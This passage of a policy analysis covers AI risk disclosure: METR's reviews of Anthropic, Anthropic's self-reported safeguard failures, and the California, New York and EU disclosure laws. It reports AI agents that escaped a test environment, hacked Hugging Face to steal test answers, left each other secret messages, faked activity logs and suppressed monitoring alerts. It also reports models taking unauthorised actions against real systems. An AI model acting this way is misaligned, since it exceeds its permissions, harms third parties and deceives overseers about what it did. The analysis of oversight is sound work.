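The difference also affected Anthropic's safety policy, which sets an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing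 suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the company could also have been preparing the announcement for weeks.

### Failures that Anthropic reported itself

Some of the most damaging information about Anthropic has come from the company itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a failure in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talked to the models and gave feedback used to improve them.

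About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many with checks too weak to stop even a less sophisticated attacker. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters' blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning when a conversation should have triggered one.

Anthropic later used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

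The search suggests that a disaster is unlikely, although it could have missed misuse that Claude Sonnet 5 did not recognise. Most of the 133 million exchanges presumably had nothing to do with biology. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. It also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractors' platforms. Anthropic now says that the rating should have been "low".

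The August report described another failure on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and had used the models for purposes outside their assigned work. One of them was Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, which was exposed without biological filters for about two weeks. The company stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the model itself or reached customers' data.

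Anthropic has also published several accounts of its models breaking into real computer systems during security tests. On 30 July it reported three such incidents, which it found by searching about 141,000 test records. A contractor's test was supposed to run in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents a failure of operational security and says Anthropic plans an independent review by METR.

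The first search had missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material to send to METR. They contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. METR's involvement therefore helped expose a failure before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to look through its own files again.

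Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. This casts some doubt on its earlier risk reports, which relied partly on such checks.

Outsiders were the first to find another incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. Anthropic's analysis may be useful, but the company could hardly have kept the incident quiet once the institute had reported it.

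### Openness or control

This record could mean that Anthropic is unusually honest. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits it with voluntarily revealing alarming failures, including the missing filters, training a model directly on misaligned behaviour by mistake, and letting unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

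The missing filters are the best evidence for this reading, because Anthropic could probably have repaired the fault in April without disclosing it. In the inequality from the first section, a company has more reason to confess when r, the chance that its misconduct will surface anyway, is high. For the break-ins r was substantial, since the owners of the affected systems might have noticed them. It was probably much lower for the filters, since the contractors may not have known that anything was missing and there were no logs for an investigator to find.

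The second reading is that Anthropic discloses a lot but decides what counts as a problem and how much of it the public sees. Brinsa stresses that the public received METR's verdict without most of the evidence for it. Anthropic also announced the missing filters four months after it corrected the fault, when its own search had already found no serious misuse. By then the news was much less risky for the company than it would have been in April, although waiting until the gap was closed also protected the public.

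Anthropic can also change the standard it has to meet. Its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that the company's models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. The narrower definition may describe the danger better, but the organisation under review made the change, as happened when American agencies moved AI tools out of the "high-impact" category.

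Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report and gave it access to the company's messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was candid and largely faithful, but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, and suggested that the company could have summarized the incident without revealing secrets. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them in the report, but left the incident out.

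A review by the company's own product is poor evidence of independence, and the conflict of interest is acknowledged in the text. The review was still useful because readers learned from it that the incident had happened. METR or another outside reviewer could now ask to examine the incident. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, could also demand an external audit of the risk reports, but had not done so by mid-August.

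The two readings are compatible. Anthropic has been most open about failures it had already repaired, and most secretive about evidence of how fast its research is moving. That evidence is commercially valuable and could also be dangerous to share. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did name the acceleration as his first concern in September and called on the industry to slow down. But the published study omits most of the details outsiders would need to judge how much to worry.

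METR's reviews have still changed what the public knows. They exposed a miscounted survey, weak arguments for agreed conclusions, and a public estimate stated with more certainty than the private one. METR could do this because Anthropic gave it access, and nothing suggests that a less willing company would have to do the same.

METR said it tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. A company could leave the first round without the public noticing, but the names of those that finished are now public, so people can at least ask why if Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI is missing from the second.

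## Laws that require AI developers to disclose risks

Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest AI developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Unlike METR's reviews, these laws apply whether or not a developer agrees. The two American laws leave most of the checking to the companies, while the EU law lets a regulator test the models.

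### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train. Those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, are "large" developers and have extra duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the company's website, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain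 crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, protect their models from theft and respond to incidents. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the law sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

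Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public report is due only when a company makes a model available to others, so an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2 would not require one.

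SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A company has to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and say how far they were involved, but it can report that they weren't involved at all. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

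Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. They do not need approval before redacting, and SB 53 does not require them to keep the logs or test results behind their reports.

Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking these penalties, though the state might be able to sue it under other laws.

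### The hack that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reports.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

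This is because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the definition require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. An autonomous attack that hurt nobody and caused $900 million of damage would probably not qualify under any of them.

The fourth kind does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to elicit that behaviour. METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deception of this kind. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Snow spoke before that report came out, and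 the law still permits his reading.

The public learned about the hack from OpenAI and the investigators to whom it gave access. OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The public would not necessarily have learned more from a mandatory report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires only "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

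The exemption also makes it hard to know how often companies have reported incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a stricter bill than California's, then amended it to match California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety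 and transparency bill*, also reports pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The final act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also copies California's requirements for a framework and for a report on each new model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). As in California, developers must describe how they handle third-party evaluations. Companies may therefore be able to satisfy both states with one set of documents.

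New York's RAISE Act adds a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). It also gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A dedicated office may notice missing or empty documents sooner than an attorney general with many other duties. The law has no enforcement record yet.

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

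### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many more companies. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of this. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce any risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

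A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a detailed safety report before they release a model with systemic risk. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. Companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

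The public sees less of this than the AI Office does. Under the code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and safety reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. But unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, the Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts, test a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary) and order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

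The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations that trigger the main safety duties | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 | more than 10^25 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
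| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could be fined.

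### Published policies and proof of compliance

SB 53 mostly leads AI developers to publish safety policies, not the records outsiders would need to check whether developers follow them. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the appearance of more such documents is weak evidence that the law has changed what companies do.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has followed it. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Before the law, a company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment.

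The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises in its framework that outsiders will test every new model for eight weeks, and another promises only to consult outsiders "where appropriate". If both skip the outside tests, only the first has clearly broken the law. A company can also replace a strict framework with a looser one, as long as it publishes its reasons. Anthropic's change to its biological-weapons threshold shows how much a few words in such a policy can matter.

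*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own precautions and government bodies checking their claims. This is a reasonable aim when nobody knows which precautions work, but so far the government's checking is much less developed than the part left to companies. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough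 information about serious incidents.

It also shows how few people can do this work. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. The state benefits from hiring experts, but its reviewers may expect to work later for the companies they review.

California is reconsidering its approach. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now want a stronger SB 53.

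### Protection for whistleblowers

If the state does not inspect companies, it has to rely on employees to report false statements and hidden risks. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, but the law does not protect them if they go to the press.

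An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

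These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. For example, a product engineer at a frontier developer might discover that an agent has been switching off its monitoring. California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer for reporting something illegal. If the danger is serious but breaks no law, a colleague on the safety team is protected for reporting it, but the engineer might not be.

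Contractors have a similar problem because SB 53 protects only employees. Some contractors are well placed to notice failures like Anthropic's missing biological filters.

The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, are broader. They protect contractors and allow people to go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

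### Investigations under older laws

The most forceful demands for information have come from officials using laws that don't mention AI. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), state Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August 2026 and in late September served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony.

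On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

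OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and cooperated with Bonta's office. The complaint presents only one side, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding some documents. OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents.

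Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, so it would take 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law has no threshold of 50 casualties, and Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. No penalty imposed under SB 53 is publicly known. If the state can get only a "smattering" of information with a subpoena, as Bonta alleges, it is unlikely to learn much more from a summary the company writes itself.

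The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using its older authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

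A consumer regulator can check a company's public claims even if no law requires the company to disclose incidents. If a restaurant advertises that its chicken is always kept cold, the regulator can ask for the temperature log to check. An AI company that publicly describes its safeguards makes a similar claim, so a regulator could ask for records that show whether the description is true. The company can contest the demand, but it cannot choose the investigator or decide what the investigator may examine.

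Consumer law alone would give companies a reason to say less, because a company that makes no claims is harder to accuse of deception. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework. Disclosure laws and consumer laws may therefore work better together, because officials can use consumer law to investigate whether the required statements are true.

Investigations are a poor substitute for regular monitoring because they usually start after something has gone wrong. If an investigation ends without a case, the public may never see the documents. The FTC also chooses its targets, so it might not investigate a company the government favours. Anthropic has said the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

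### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. A draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, included independent audits and duties that varied with a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors wanted national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

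Congress had three stronger proposals by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would have independent organisations evaluate the models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use.

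Unlike the reviewers companies now invite, government evaluators would not depend on a company to renew their contract, and they could examine models it never intended to sell. But an evaluator who spent years in one company's offices might come to sympathise with its staff, as Tirole's supervisors did with their workers. Rotating evaluators between companies would help. The government could also misuse the evaluators' access against a company it disliked, which is a serious concern after its dispute with Anthropic, so Congress or the courts would need some way to check the evaluators.

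The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The regulator could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

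The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 3 December its AI task force and company leaders agreed that frontier developers would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, but the accord is not binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups had argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

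### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Companies worry that mandatory reports will leak. Details of a model's training would help competitors, and details of its weaknesses would help attackers. SB 53 allows redactions and restricts confidential summaries to officials with a specific need to read them. These protections are probably enough for the short summaries it requires. Leaks are a stronger objection to the EU's access to source code and the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators, since both involve much more valuable secrets.

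Others expect mandates to produce paperwork instead of safety. A company can complete much of California's model report without thinking about risk, and a law firm can draft a framework that commits the company to very little. This is a good argument against weak mandates, but it is less persuasive against mandates backed by repeat checks like those in the Gujarat trial.

Cost is a greater concern for small companies, which cannot spread it over billions of dollars in sales. California and New York have largely addressed this by limiting the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with huge investments and few customers could train a very capable model without being subject to most of the rules. SB 53 states that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future, and requires California's Department of Technology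 to review the thresholds every year, starting by January 2027.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies will stop writing down their doubts. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that it is dangerous to publish candid research, or even to commission it. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to send. The law keeps those summaries from the public but does not rule out the state using them against the company.

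Full immunity would go too far, as it would for New York City's hiring audits. Congress or the states could instead reduce penalties for companies that promptly report and fix problems, and increase them for concealment. They could also specify which tests companies must run and which records they must keep.
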